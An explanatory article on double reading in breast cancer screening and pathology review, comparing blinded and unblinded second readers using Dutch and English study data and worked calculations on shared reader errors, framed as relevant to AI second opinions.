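# Blinded and unblinded second readings in radiology and pathology, and what they imply for AI second opinions

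## What a second reading is and how it is judged

In double reading, two people each assess the same medical image or tissue slides before the result is final. In breast cancer screening in much of Europe, two readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, from women who mostly have no symptoms. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023). Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, ask a colleague for a second look at only some of their cases. In either field, the second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision, and this affects which mistakes the pair can catch. The choice of whether to show the first decision also comes up when the second reader is an AI system, or when one AI system reviews another's answer.

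### One mammogram, one biopsy

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed screening units in the southern Netherlands from 2013 to 2015. At these units, a mammographer took the images and noted whether she would recall the woman, meaning call her back for further tests (Dutch papers often call this "referral"). Her note did not count as an official reading. A radiologist then compared the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, if there were any, and graded them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Grades 1 and 2 meant no recall. Grades 0, 4 and 5 meant recall, with grade 0 used for a finding that needs further investigation before anyone can judge it.

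A second radiologist now grades the same images without seeing the first grade. In this region, the programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted her back. Her general practitioner sent her to a hospital breast unit, where staff examined her, took more images, and did a biopsy if suspicion remained. The staff knew the type of abnormality and its grade, but not whether one or both radiologists had asked for the recall.

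In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires double reading and expects women to have their results within two weeks, according to its guidance for image reading (updated March 2024). After the second reading, each case goes into one of five groups. Women in the "recall to assessment" group come back for tests, while those in the "routine recall" group return to ordinary screening. The other three groups are for images with technical problems, cases that await earlier mammograms, and cases that need a further decision, usually because the two readers disagreed.

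Suppose the woman does have a biopsy. A pathologist examines slides of the tissue and drafts a diagnosis of abnormal cells in a milk duct that fall short of cancer. The pathologist's department requires a colleague to review every borderline breast case. The colleague thinks the cells amount to an early cancer confined to the duct. The two sit down at the microscope together, agree on a diagnosis and issue one report, which the surgeon uses to plan treatment.

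The second pathologist in this invented case was consulted at the right time by the standard of the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026). The guideline calls for review before the diagnosis is final, and counts a review as timely if it ends before treatment begins. This is partly because American patients often see their results before their doctor does, and an error in the electronic record tends to spread. Many second readings happen after the diagnosis is final. The Pathologist's *Driving Down Diagnostic Discrepancies* (2016) describes cancer cases that a hospital signs out, or issues a final report on, before it refers the patient to a larger institution for treatment and review. By then the reviewer can hardly avoid knowing the first diagnosis.

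### The four choices in any second review

Whoever sets up a second review has to decide what the second reader sees, who that reader is, which cases get a second look, and what happens when the two readers disagree.

Software largely determines what the second reader sees. English screening centres use a system with a blind option, which shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that the first reader chooses the setting and the second can change it. Paper notes may still reveal the first reader's decision, though Cooper and colleagues think readers with such high caseloads rarely have time to look at them. A reader can also be blind to only some opinions. The radiologists in Coolen's study could see the mammographer's note but not each other's grades. European guidance once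 recommended blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research studies.

A blinded second reader records a decision without seeing the first reader's, while an unblinded one can see it, whether or not they look. The word "independent" doesn't reliably distinguish the two, so anyone who meets it in a paper has to check what the second reader could see. Most people would take it to mean blinded, and the NHS guidance uses it that way. But some Dutch papers use it for unblinded reading, including those by Coolen and colleagues and by Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, whose second readers had access to the first opinion but aimed not to see it before making up their own minds. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, write that Danish radiologists "coded their readings independently",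 which also sounds like blinding. Cooper and colleagues say that both readers assessed the mammograms independently, yet the second reader was blinded for only 34.2% of the women. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) treat independence and blinding as separate properties ("independent or dependent, blinded or not").

In England, radiologists, breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers can be readers if they each read at least 5,000 cases a year. Ideally, an inexperienced reader works with an experienced one. The 13 radiologists in Coolen's study each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The College of American Pathologists wants the reviewer to have at least as much expertise as the first pathologist. But even two very experienced readers may well misread the same cases if they trained in the same place.

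Breast programmes give every mammogram a second reading, but pathology departments have to choose which cases to review. The College suggests considering organs and diagnoses that a department seldom sees, and using the department's own error records to find weak areas. A department can also make review mandatory for certain types of case. The choice of cases affects the measured error rate. In the evidence behind the guideline, rates ranged from 0.1% to 10.0%, depending on the method of review and the type of case. A department that reviews only its hardest slides can have a higher error rate than one that reviews a random sample, even if its pathologists are better.

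A programme must also decide how to handle discordant readings, where the two readers disagree. It can recall the patient on a single positive reading, as Coolen's did. It can also have the readers discuss the case until they agree (consensus), or hand it to a third reader or a group (arbitration). If the second reader sees the first decision and goes along with it, there is no disagreement to resolve.

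### Counting the results: 10,000 invented women

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 women. Two blinded readers look at every mammogram, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader asks for it. It recalls 400 women. Hospital tests find cancer in 60 of them and clear the other 340. Of the 9,600 women with a negative screen, 20 are diagnosed with breast cancer during the next two years, before their next screen is due, and these are called interval cancers.

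| Measure | What it counts | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back | 400 ÷ 10,000 | 4.0% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 60 ÷ 10 | 6.0 per 1,000 |
| False positive rate | Recalls without cancer per 1,000 women screened | 340 ÷ 10 | 34 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 60 ÷ 400 | 15% |
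| Interval cancer rate | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | 20 ÷ 10 | 2.0 per 1,000 |
| Programme sensitivity | Screen-detected cancers as a share of screen-detected plus interval cancers | 60 ÷ (60 + 20) | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall | 9,580 ÷ 9,920 | 96.6% |

The real figures from Coolen's region are similar. Out of 99,013 screens, the programme recalled 3,562 women (3.6%) and found 704 cancers, a positive predictive value of 19.8%. Another 162 cancers appeared before the next screening round, so programme sensitivity was 704 ÷ 866, or 81%.

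No single measure is enough, because a programme can improve one at the expense of another. In the invented group, the first reader alone might have recalled 330 women and found 54 cancers. Without the second reader, the recall rate would fall to 3.3% and the positive predictive value would rise to 16.4% (54 ÷ 330). Both measures would improve, but the programme would find six fewer cancers. The second reader added 70 recalls and six cancers, or nearly twelve recalls for each extra cancer. Whether the extra cancers justify the extra recalls depends on how much a needless recall harms a woman and how much she gains from an earlier diagnosis. The cancer detection rate doesn't measure that gain, because it counts an aggressive tumour and a harmless one alike. Coolen and colleagues point out that some of the small cancers found at screening would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime.

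Programme sensitivity comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is easy to misread. Calculating the first reader's sensitivity in the invented group requires a guess about what would have happened to the six women whose cancers only the second reader saw if they had not been recalled. If all six cancers had been diagnosed before the next screen, sensitivity would be 54 ÷ 80, or 67.5%. If three had gone undetected until the next screen, they would not count as interval cancers, and sensitivity would be 54 ÷ 77, or about 70%. Nobody can observe which would have happened, because the programme did recall those women. Coolen and colleagues accept that their design cannot compare interval cancer rates between single and double reading.

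Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. Dutch women are screened every two years and English women every three, so Cooper and colleagues count interval cancers over three years. If a third year added 12 cancers to the invented group, sensitivity would drop from 75% to 65% (60 ÷ 92) with the same readers and images. Some of those cancers would not have existed at the time of the screen, since Duijm and colleagues note that a considerable share of interval cancers are new ones that develop between screening rounds. It is therefore safer to compare two ways of reading within one programme than to compare a Dutch sensitivity with an English one.

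### Why pathology has no interval cancers

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure, but a screening programme can use them to find mistakes that no reader noticed. English services receive figures on them every year. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* describes reviewing these cases as especially valuable teaching for readers.

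Pathologists have no equally regular way to find their errors. A screening programme sends most women home until the next round, so a missed cancer has time to show itself before a fixed date. A biopsy or the surgery that follows it often removes the growth, so its later course can't show whether the diagnosis was right. If a pathologist calls a harmless growth cancer, the surgeon removes it and the patient stays well, just as if a cancer had been cured. If a pathologist calls an early cancer harmless but the biopsy happened to remove all of it, the patient also stays well. Some errors are discovered when the disease returns, but there is no next screening round to set a date for counting them.

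The way readings are judged is also circular. Cooper and colleagues score mammogram readers against biopsy-proven cancer, so a pathologist's opinion is the standard for the radiologist's. Pathologists have no such outside standard for most of their own work. As a partial exception, a laboratory can compare the quick diagnosis from frozen tissue, made during an operation, with the one from properly prepared slides, or compare a diagnosis from loose cells with a later tissue biopsy, but both sides of these comparisons are still pathologists' readings.

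Second readings are often judged indirectly, by the number of amended reports, which are reports a department corrects after issuing them. This number includes only the errors that someone caught, so a department can lower it by checking less carefully. If the second pathologist goes along with a wrong first diagnosis, the report isn't amended and the case counts as a success.

Researchers therefore tend to use a reference diagnosis. They collect a set of slides, usually have a panel of experts agree on a diagnosis for each one, and score other pathologists against it. This works well for clear cases and worst for borderline ones, such as early abnormal growth or tumour grading, where the College of American Pathologists reports poor agreement between observers. Those are also the cases where a second opinion seems most useful. A pathologist who disagrees with the panel on such a slide may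 be wrong, or may have applied a different cutoff where the right cutoff is disputed.

### Anchoring and shared error

A second reading can repeat the first reading's mistake. In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith called this an alliterative error, after the repeated sounds of alliteration. As Cooper and colleagues retell it, one radiologist misses an abnormality or makes too much of a harmless finding, and then the same radiologist or a different one reaches the same wrong conclusion in a later reading. Smith attributed this to radiologists reading the earlier results before they decide, and then tending to adopt the same position.

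The more general term is anchoring, which means moving towards an earlier opinion because one has seen it. Anchoring does no harm when the earlier opinion is right, and may even prevent the second reader from making a mistake. But the second reader does not know whether the earlier opinion is right.

*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* (2023) describes three successive chest X-rays of one patient in which radiologists missed the same plainly visible round structure each time. The case report attributes the first miss to a simple error of judgement and considers the second and third more likely alliterative. That may be right, but the structure could have looked unimportant to the later radiologists for the same reasons it did to the first, even if they had not seen an earlier report. That would be a shared error, a mistake two readers both make because the case is hard or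 their training is alike. We cannot determine from one patient's films whether earlier reports influenced the later readings or the radiologists made a shared error.

In the invented group there were 80 cancers, and the first reader missed 26 of them. Suppose the second reader also missed 26, or about a third. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, the second reader would have missed about a third of the first reader's 26, which is eight or nine cancers. Instead, the second reader missed 20 of them and caught six. Both readers were blinded, so copying cannot explain the extra shared misses. Some of the 20 cancers were probably invisible to anyone on the day, and others looked harmless to both readers.

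Suppose the second reader can see the first reader's decisions, and the number of cancers missed by both readers rises from 20 to 23, with nothing else changed. The three extra misses are due to anchoring, and they lower programme sensitivity from 75% to 71% (57 ÷ 80). Hiding the first decision would prevent those three misses but not the other 20. Catching those would require a reader who makes mistakes on different cases, or a better image.

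## How many missed cancers a second reader can find

How many missed cancers a second reader can catch depends on how often each reader misses a cancer and how often both miss the same one.

### The chance that both readers miss

Call the first reader's chance of missing a cancer p₁ and the second reader's p₂. For every cancer, give each reader a score of 1 for missing it and 0 for finding it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product over many cancers is the chance of a joint miss. Covariance is, by definition, this average product minus the product of the two averages, p₁ and p₂. Rearranging gives:

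chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

If the readers' misses are independent, the covariance is zero. Otherwise it equals ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same cancers.

Suppose there are 100 cancers and each reader misses 20. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss a given cancer is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they miss four of the same cancers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that both miss a cancer rises to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so they miss 12 of the same cancers. A blinded second reader then finds eight of the first reader's 20 misses.

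If the second reader sees the first decision and copies the first reader's "no recall" in a quarter of those eight cases, they find six cancers instead of eight.

| Second reader | Missed by both | First reader's misses found | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, independent errors | 4 | 16 | 96 |
| Blinded, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 88 |
| Unblinded, same correlation, copies a quarter | 14 | 6 | 86 |

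Blinding would recover the two cancers lost to copying, but not the other 12.

Two readers' errors can correlate this strongly without any contact between them, just because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose 67 of the 100 cancers are so obvious that neither reader misses them, and the other 33 are faint enough that each reader independently has a 60% chance of missing each one. Each reader then misses about 20 (33 × 0.6), and both miss about 12 of the same cancers (33 × 0.6 × 0.6).

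### Shared misses among blinded readers

The correlation between real readers' errors is difficult to measure because nobody has a complete list of the cancers that were visible at screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) comes close to having one. It uses records from CO-OPS, an English trial of reading order, and includes only women whose second reader reported being blinded. Among those who had attended screening before, 5,577 were diagnosed with breast cancer at that screen, at the next one or in between. The first reader passed 2,802 of these women as clear and the second passed 2,675. If their errors had been independent, both readers would have passed about 1,344, but both passed 2,464.

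This gap exaggerates the shared error, since 2,117 of the cancers were found only at the next screen, typically three years later, and many would have been invisible or absent at the first one. If we assume that both readers passed all 2,117 and exclude them, 3,460 cancers remain. Of these, the first reader missed 685 (20%), the second missed 558 (16%), and both missed 347 (10%). If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 110. The correlation between their errors is just under 0.5, close to that in the invented example, and the second reader flagged about half of the cancers the first reader missed.

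This is a rough calculation from the published table, and Quinn and colleagues did not make it. The true correlation would be higher if a reader had flagged some of the cancers found at the next screen, and lower if some of the interval cancers had not yet formed. Some readers who reported being blinded may also have looked at the first reader's decision.

### Extra cancers in England and the Netherlands

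The largest count of cancers flagged only by second readers comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018), which analysed a year of routine records from 33 English centres. The centres screened 805,206 women and found 7,055 cancers, and the second reader alone had flagged 627 of these (8.9%). These figures mix blinded and unblinded readings. Only 12 of the 33 centres blinded their second readers, according to Yee's report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* Coolen's Dutch series is smaller but entirely blinded.

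The table compares the two series. DCIS, or ductal carcinoma in situ, is an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk duct. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and grade 3 tumours tend to grow fastest.

| | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| Cancers the first reader found | 6,428 (8.0 per 1,000) | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) |
| Cancers only the second reader found | 627 (0.8 per 1,000) | 82 (0.8 per 1,000) |
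| Recall rate, first reader alone | 4.76% | 3.0% |
| Recall rate if either reader can recall | 6.19% | 3.6% |
| Recall rate after arbitration | 4.08% | No arbitration |
| DCIS, first reader's cancers / second reader's extra ones | 22.0% / 30.5% | 17.5% / 25.6% |
| Size of invasive cancers, same comparison | Mean 16.7 mm / 14.2 mm | 20 mm or less: 79.5% / 86.9% |
| Grade 1 share of invasive cancers | 24.7% / 32.3% | 39.8% / 59.0% |
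| Grade 3 share of invasive cancers | 20.9% / 14.9% | 12.4% / 14.8% |

In both countries the second reader added about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The Dutch second readers added 612 recalls for their 82 extra cancers, or 7.5 per cancer. If the English centres had recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, they would have made 11,562 more recalls than the first readers alone, or about 18 for each of the 627 extra cancers. Arbitration brought the English recall rate below that of the first readers alone.

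The English comparison probably overstates the second reader's contribution a little. The first reader's 6,428 cancers exclude any that the first reader flagged but arbitration decided not to recall, and a programme with a single reader would have found those.

The second reader's extra recalls in the Netherlands were for less obvious findings. About three quarters were graded BI-RADS 0, against 62% of the first reader's recalls, and architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue) was more common. Of the women recalled, 13.4% had cancer, compared with 21.0% of those the first reader recalled. But 69% of them needed only imaging to determine whether they had cancer, so the typical false alarm was also milder.

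Coolen and colleagues traced the interval cancers, which give a rough idea of how many cancers remained to be found. The first readers missed 250 of the region's 866 cancers. The second radiologist caught 82 of these, a third. A supervising radiologist found another six by reviewing mammograms that only the mammographer had thought suspicious, and the remaining 162 were the interval cancers. Some of those were probably not visible on the mammograms, so the second radiologist probably caught more than a third of the missed cancers that could be seen.

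A smaller study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, is less favourable to double reading. Among 28,636 women in Spain, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, and the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant. The 11 extra cancers are still an increase of 8%, similar to the English one, and a study with so few cancers was unlikely to confirm a gain of that size. Its researchers concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. Coolen and colleagues doubt that returning to single reading in the Netherlands would save much, because radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a screen in 2014.

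All of these comparisons treat the first reader in a pair as if they were reading alone. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may read differently when there is no second reader to catch what they miss. A lone reader might recall more women and find some of the cancers credited here to the second reader, or might recall fewer women and find fewer cancers. The screening records can't show which would happen.

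### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

The additional cancers a second reader finds tend to be smaller and less aggressive, and more of them are DCIS. In the Dutch series, only the difference in grade was statistically significant. The other differences were in the same direction as in the English results, but with 82 cancers they would have had to be very large to reach significance.

The second reader may be finding dangerous cancers early, which is the purpose of screening, or adding to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Once a patient has had surgery, nobody can tell which kind of cancer it was. In Coolen's series, 81 of the 82 women with extra cancers had an operation, including 20 who had a mastectomy.

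Overdiagnosis can be seen only in whole populations. Cancer Research UK's *Overdiagnosis when finding cancer can do more harm than good* (2025) gives the example of South Korea, where hospitals began offering cheap thyroid cancer screening in 1999. Diagnoses rose dramatically within a decade, without a corresponding rise in deaths. Treatment had not improved enough to explain this, so many of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

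Size alone is weak evidence of whether a tumour is dangerous, since a 14 mm tumour can be harmless or a dangerous one caught in time. Grade is more informative, and it suggests that the extra cancers are a mixture of the two. Applying the English percentages to the 600 extra cancers of known type gives roughly 28% low-grade (grade 1 invasive cancers and low-grade DCIS) and 28% high-grade (grade 3 and high-grade DCIS). Among the first reader's cancers, about 21% were low-grade and 30% high-grade. Overdiagnosis is therefore likely to be more common among the second reader's cancers, but it would be wrong to dismiss them as trivial.

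Published estimates of overdiagnosis cover all screen-detected cancers. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports that 9.5% are overdiagnosed in a programme that screens women every three years from 50 to 70, or 3.7% after adjusting for differences between women who attend and women who don't. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* gives an American estimate of 15.4% by Ryser and colleagues, with the share rising from 11.5% at a first screen at age 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74.

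Suppose 30% of the second reader's cancers were overdiagnosed, about twice the American average. Of the 82 extra cancers the Dutch second readers found, about 57 would then have mattered, with nearly 11 extra recalls for each instead of 7.5. The other 25 or so women would have had a cancer diagnosis, and almost always surgery, without benefit. Most of the extra cancers would still have been worth finding, but a programme that counted all 82 as a benefit would overstate what second reading achieved.

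Interval cancers would be a better test. If second readers find cancers that matter, fewer women should return with symptoms before the next screen. The Spanish study reports 16 interval cancers after double reading and 27 after single reading. The difference is the 11 extra cancers that double reading found, so the calculation assumes that all of them would have surfaced before the next screen. A University of Warwick project called POSTBOx more directly examined the medical records of women screened before and after the change from one reader to two. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening* lists it as completed.

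### Trying to separate the readers' errors

The formula suggests another way to improve a pair of readers besides blinding, which is to make it less likely that both miss the same cancer. CO-OPS tried to do this by changing the order of the mammograms.

In England, both readers normally work through a batch of mammograms in the same order. Radar operators and others who do repetitive visual searches have been known to miss more as time goes on, so two tired readers might both miss a cancer near the end of a batch. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed that one reader go forwards and the other backwards, so that each would be at their best for different women.

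Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomised 37,688 batches from 46 centres, covering 1,194,147 women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. They disagreed about 3.43% of women when the orders were opposite and 3.48% when they were the same. If reversing the order had led the readers to make errors on different women, disagreements should have become more common.

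The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women to four more. Second readers in England find about eight extra cancers per 10,000 women, so the trial rules out a gain of more than half that, but not a smaller one.

The most likely reason for the result is that tiredness was not causing readers to miss cancers, so shifting it to different women could not help. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers became faster, and their sensitivity did not fall. Their recall rate dropped from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, mostly because they recalled fewer women without cancer. A Norwegian study did find a slight drop in cancers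 detected over a session, so the finding may not hold everywhere.

Choosing a different second reader has more obvious potential to find missed cancers. In the earlier Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues, single reading found 492 cancers and second readings found 37 more. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of those 37. Individual radiologists' sensitivity in single reading ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and years of experience did not explain the differences. A second reading by one of the better radiologists would evidently find many more missed cancers than one by a colleague picked at random.

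Duijm and colleagues also had pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, read every mammogram. Acting on everything the radiographers flagged, in place of a second radiologist's reading, would have added 87 cancers to the 492 and raised the recall rate from 1.24% to 1.96%, compared with 1.36% for two radiologists. The radiographers may have noticed different things, or they may have been more willing to recall women, which usually finds more cancers whatever the reader's training. We can't tell which from this study.

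### Beyond mammography

*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies of double reading by radiologists, excluding mammography, other screening, and checks on trainees' reports. A second reading generally increased sensitivity and lowered specificity, as it does in breast screening when either reader can recall a patient for more tests.

Some of these studies measured the sensitivity of one reader and of two readers together, which is enough to estimate how much the readers' misses overlapped. The correlations below come from the joint-miss formula, assuming that both readers had the same miss rate and that a finding counted if either reader reported it.

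| Examination | One reader's sensitivity | Two readers, if errors were independent | Two readers, measured | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | 33% | 55% | 46% | 0.4 |
| Chest CT for small nodules | 50% | 75% | 63% | 0.5 |
| Barium X-ray of the large bowel | 68% | 90% | 82% | 0.4 |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 96% | 91% | 0.3 |

These figures are rough, and the first three rows come from studies of only 100, 20 and 60 cases. Still, the pattern is consistent with the English mammograms. Two readers find more than one reader does, but a good deal less than they would if their errors were independent. False alarms also increased, with specificity falling from 92% to 87% for the chest X-rays and from 88% to 81% for breast MRI.

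In the chest X-ray study, pairs of radiologists who read together and had to agree reached 37% sensitivity, compared with 46% for two separate readings, though the pairs lost no specificity. In the nodule study, one radiologist with detection software reached 76–85% sensitivity, well above that of two radiologists. Software can evidently find nodules that a second radiologist misses, but in another study of chest CT it also produced more false positives than the human readers did.

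In ordinary hospital work, the gain from a second reading varies widely. The rate of significant discrepancies between first and second readings ranged from 0.4% to 22% across the studies in the review. Emergency head scans were at the low end, with specialists finding four clinically significant errors in 1,081 cases. Disagreement was far more common for CT scans of injured patients, at 26–37% in three studies, but it didn't always change the patient's care. In one of those studies, radiologists disagreed on 30% of scans and doctors changed the patient's care in 2.3%.

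The highest rates tended to come from studies in which a specialist reread a generalist's scans. Many of these studies also treated the specialist's opinion as the correct answer, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's mistake. Geijer and Geijer recognise this bias, but still suspect that having a specialist do the first reading would be more efficient than adding a second reader.

Geijer and Geijer found only two studies that came close to the situation they most wanted to evaluate, in which a second radiologist sees the first report and checks the case before the report is final. In Norway, where hospital radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations, double reading took an estimated 20–25% of working hours in the departments concerned. Geijer and Geijer suggest limiting systematic double reading to high-risk types of examination.

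## Whether the second mammogram reader should see the first decision

Two large studies have compared blinded and unblinded second readers in working screening programmes, one in the Netherlands and one in England. Blinding raised the recall rate in the Dutch programme but was associated with a slightly lower recall rate in the English one. The programmes handle discordant readings differently, which probably explains most of the contradiction.

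### Alternating months in the Netherlands

Cooper and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading in a screening programme. Klompenhouwer and colleagues ran it in the southern Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011, on 87,487 digital mammograms. The programme switched between the two methods every month. It recalled every woman for whom either radiologist recommended it, without arbitration. The researchers followed the women for two years to find interval cancers.

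| | Blinded months | Unblinded months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 44,491 | 42,996 | |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% | < 0.001 |
| False positives, as a share of screens | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| Cancer detection rate, per 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 0.01 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 0.51 |

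Switching by month is a fairly strong design. Both groups came from one region, so differences between centres can't explain the results, and season and gradual changes in the women attending should have little effect. It is weaker than randomising individual women, because the radiologists knew which kind of month it was and may have changed their behaviour in other ways.

With blinding, there were 44 more recalls, nine more cancers found at screening and six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women. That is about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found at screening. In Coolen's later series from the same part of the country, adding a blinded second reader to a single reader led to 7.5 extra recalls per extra cancer. If the nine extra cancers are real, hiding the first decision from the second reader was a reasonable trade-off for a Dutch programme that already paid for two readers.

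Some of the recalled women had a core biopsy, in which a doctor takes a thin cylinder of tissue through a hollow needle. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded double reading* that, with blinding, ultrasound-guided biopsies rose from 6.0 to 7.5 per 1,000 screens and X-ray-guided biopsies from 6.6 to 8.1. Together that is 30 more biopsies per 10,000 women, about 24 of them in women who turned out not to have cancer. Ultrasound-guided biopsies in women without cancer nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000. The share of biopsies that found cancer did not differ significantly (p = 0.103), so doctors seem to have done more biopsies mainly because they saw more women rather than because they became much less selective about whom to biopsy.

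### Did blinding find more cancers?

Later papers often treat the higher detection rate as an established result. Coolen and colleagues write that blinding gave a higher cancer detection rate, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* makes the same claim. Cooper and colleagues report that the Dutch study found no difference in detection, but later in the same discussion they summarise it as showing that blinding increases the number of cancers detected.

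The p-value of 0.14 means that if blinding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in seven. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published rates runs from 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women with blinding to 2.0 more. The detection rates alone therefore don't establish whether blinding finds more cancers or makes no difference.

The sensitivity result is better evidence than the detection rate, which depends partly on how many women with cancer happened to attend in each kind of month. Sensitivity largely removes that source of chance because it is the share of cancers that screening detected. It also accounts for interval cancers, which were less common in the blinded months. Screen-detected and interval cancers together came to 8.9 per 1,000 women in the blinded months and 8.6 in the unblinded months, so there was about as much cancer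 to find in both, and the blinded readers found more of it.

The fall in interval cancers also suggests that some of the extra cancers the second reader found would otherwise have surfaced within two years, and so were not overdiagnosed. The published rates correspond to only about 67 interval cancers in the blinded months and 90 in the unblinded ones, and the difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

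However, a gain of 0.9 cancers per 1,000 looks too large compared with other Dutch figures. Coolen's blinded second readers added 0.8 per 1,000 in total. If unblinding reduces the gain by 0.9, an unblinded second reader would add nothing, which is hard to believe. The unblinded second readers studied by Duijm and colleagues found their 37 extra cancers among 106,093 film mammograms, or about 0.35 per 1,000. Subtracting this from Coolen's 0.8 suggests that blinding adds about 0.5 per 1,000, which would fit all three studies better than 0.9. This estimate is crude because film and digital images differ, and readers in the film study recalled far fewer women.

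### What English second readers did

Cooper and colleagues used the records of 1,119,191 women from the CO-OPS trial, which let the centres and their readers decide whether second readings were blinded. Second readers were blinded at 14 of the 43 centres and unblinded at 23, and the other six had both. Every centre sent discordant readings to arbitration.

If seeing the first decision influences second readers, they should agree with the first reader more often when they can see it. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the probability that the second reader also recalled her was 69.8% with blinding and 74.7% without. When the first reader had not recalled her, the probability that the second reader did was 2.33% with blinding and 2.32% without. These estimates are from a statistical model that accounts for the woman's age and for differences between second readers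 and between centres.

The published totals give the same pattern for all women together, without the model.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Second reader blinded | Second reader unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| First reader recalls and second reader agrees | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Second reader alone recalls | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 39.6 | 41.6 |

Blinded second readers agreed with 61% of the first readers' recalls, and unblinded ones agreed with 67%. Both groups recalled almost the same number of women whom the first reader had not recalled. In England, second readers who could see the first decision seem to have copied some recalls, but there is no sign that they copied decisions not to recall.

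The centres' results with and without blinding differed much less than the Dutch ones. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinding and 4.16% without it. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. The detection rate was 8.8 per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. For every 10,000 women, that is 20 fewer recalls with blinding and about the same number of cancers detected.

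Sensitivity, based on interval cancers over three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with blinding to 1.3 points better. The English data therefore rule out a gain close to the seven points in the Dutch study, unless some other difference between the centres masked it.

The difference in recall varied between groups of women. For a woman of average age who had been screened before, blinding was associated with 13% lower odds of recall (odds ratio 0.869). For a 60-year-old at her first screen, the odds were 8% lower (0.923). The paper's abstract presents the second figure as the overall result, although nearly four in five of the women had been screened before.

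### How much of the English difference is due to blinding

First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, 5.09% compared with 5.35%. The second reader's decision can't explain this difference, because the first reader decides first. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, that they may learn from working in a centre where people read independently, or that the centres that blind may differ in other ways, such as having more experienced staff or a different population.

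It is especially doubtful that blinding caused the higher positive predictive value. Cooper's table gives the number of cancers that first readers found, and from this their own positive predictive value can be calculated as 15.8% where the second reader was blinded and 14.5% where the second reader was not. The first readers in the blinded group therefore had a value about 9% higher, in relative terms, before any second reading took place. After arbitration, the relative difference for the programme as a whole was about 8%. Most or all of the advantage could therefore have come from the readers or the women at those centres.

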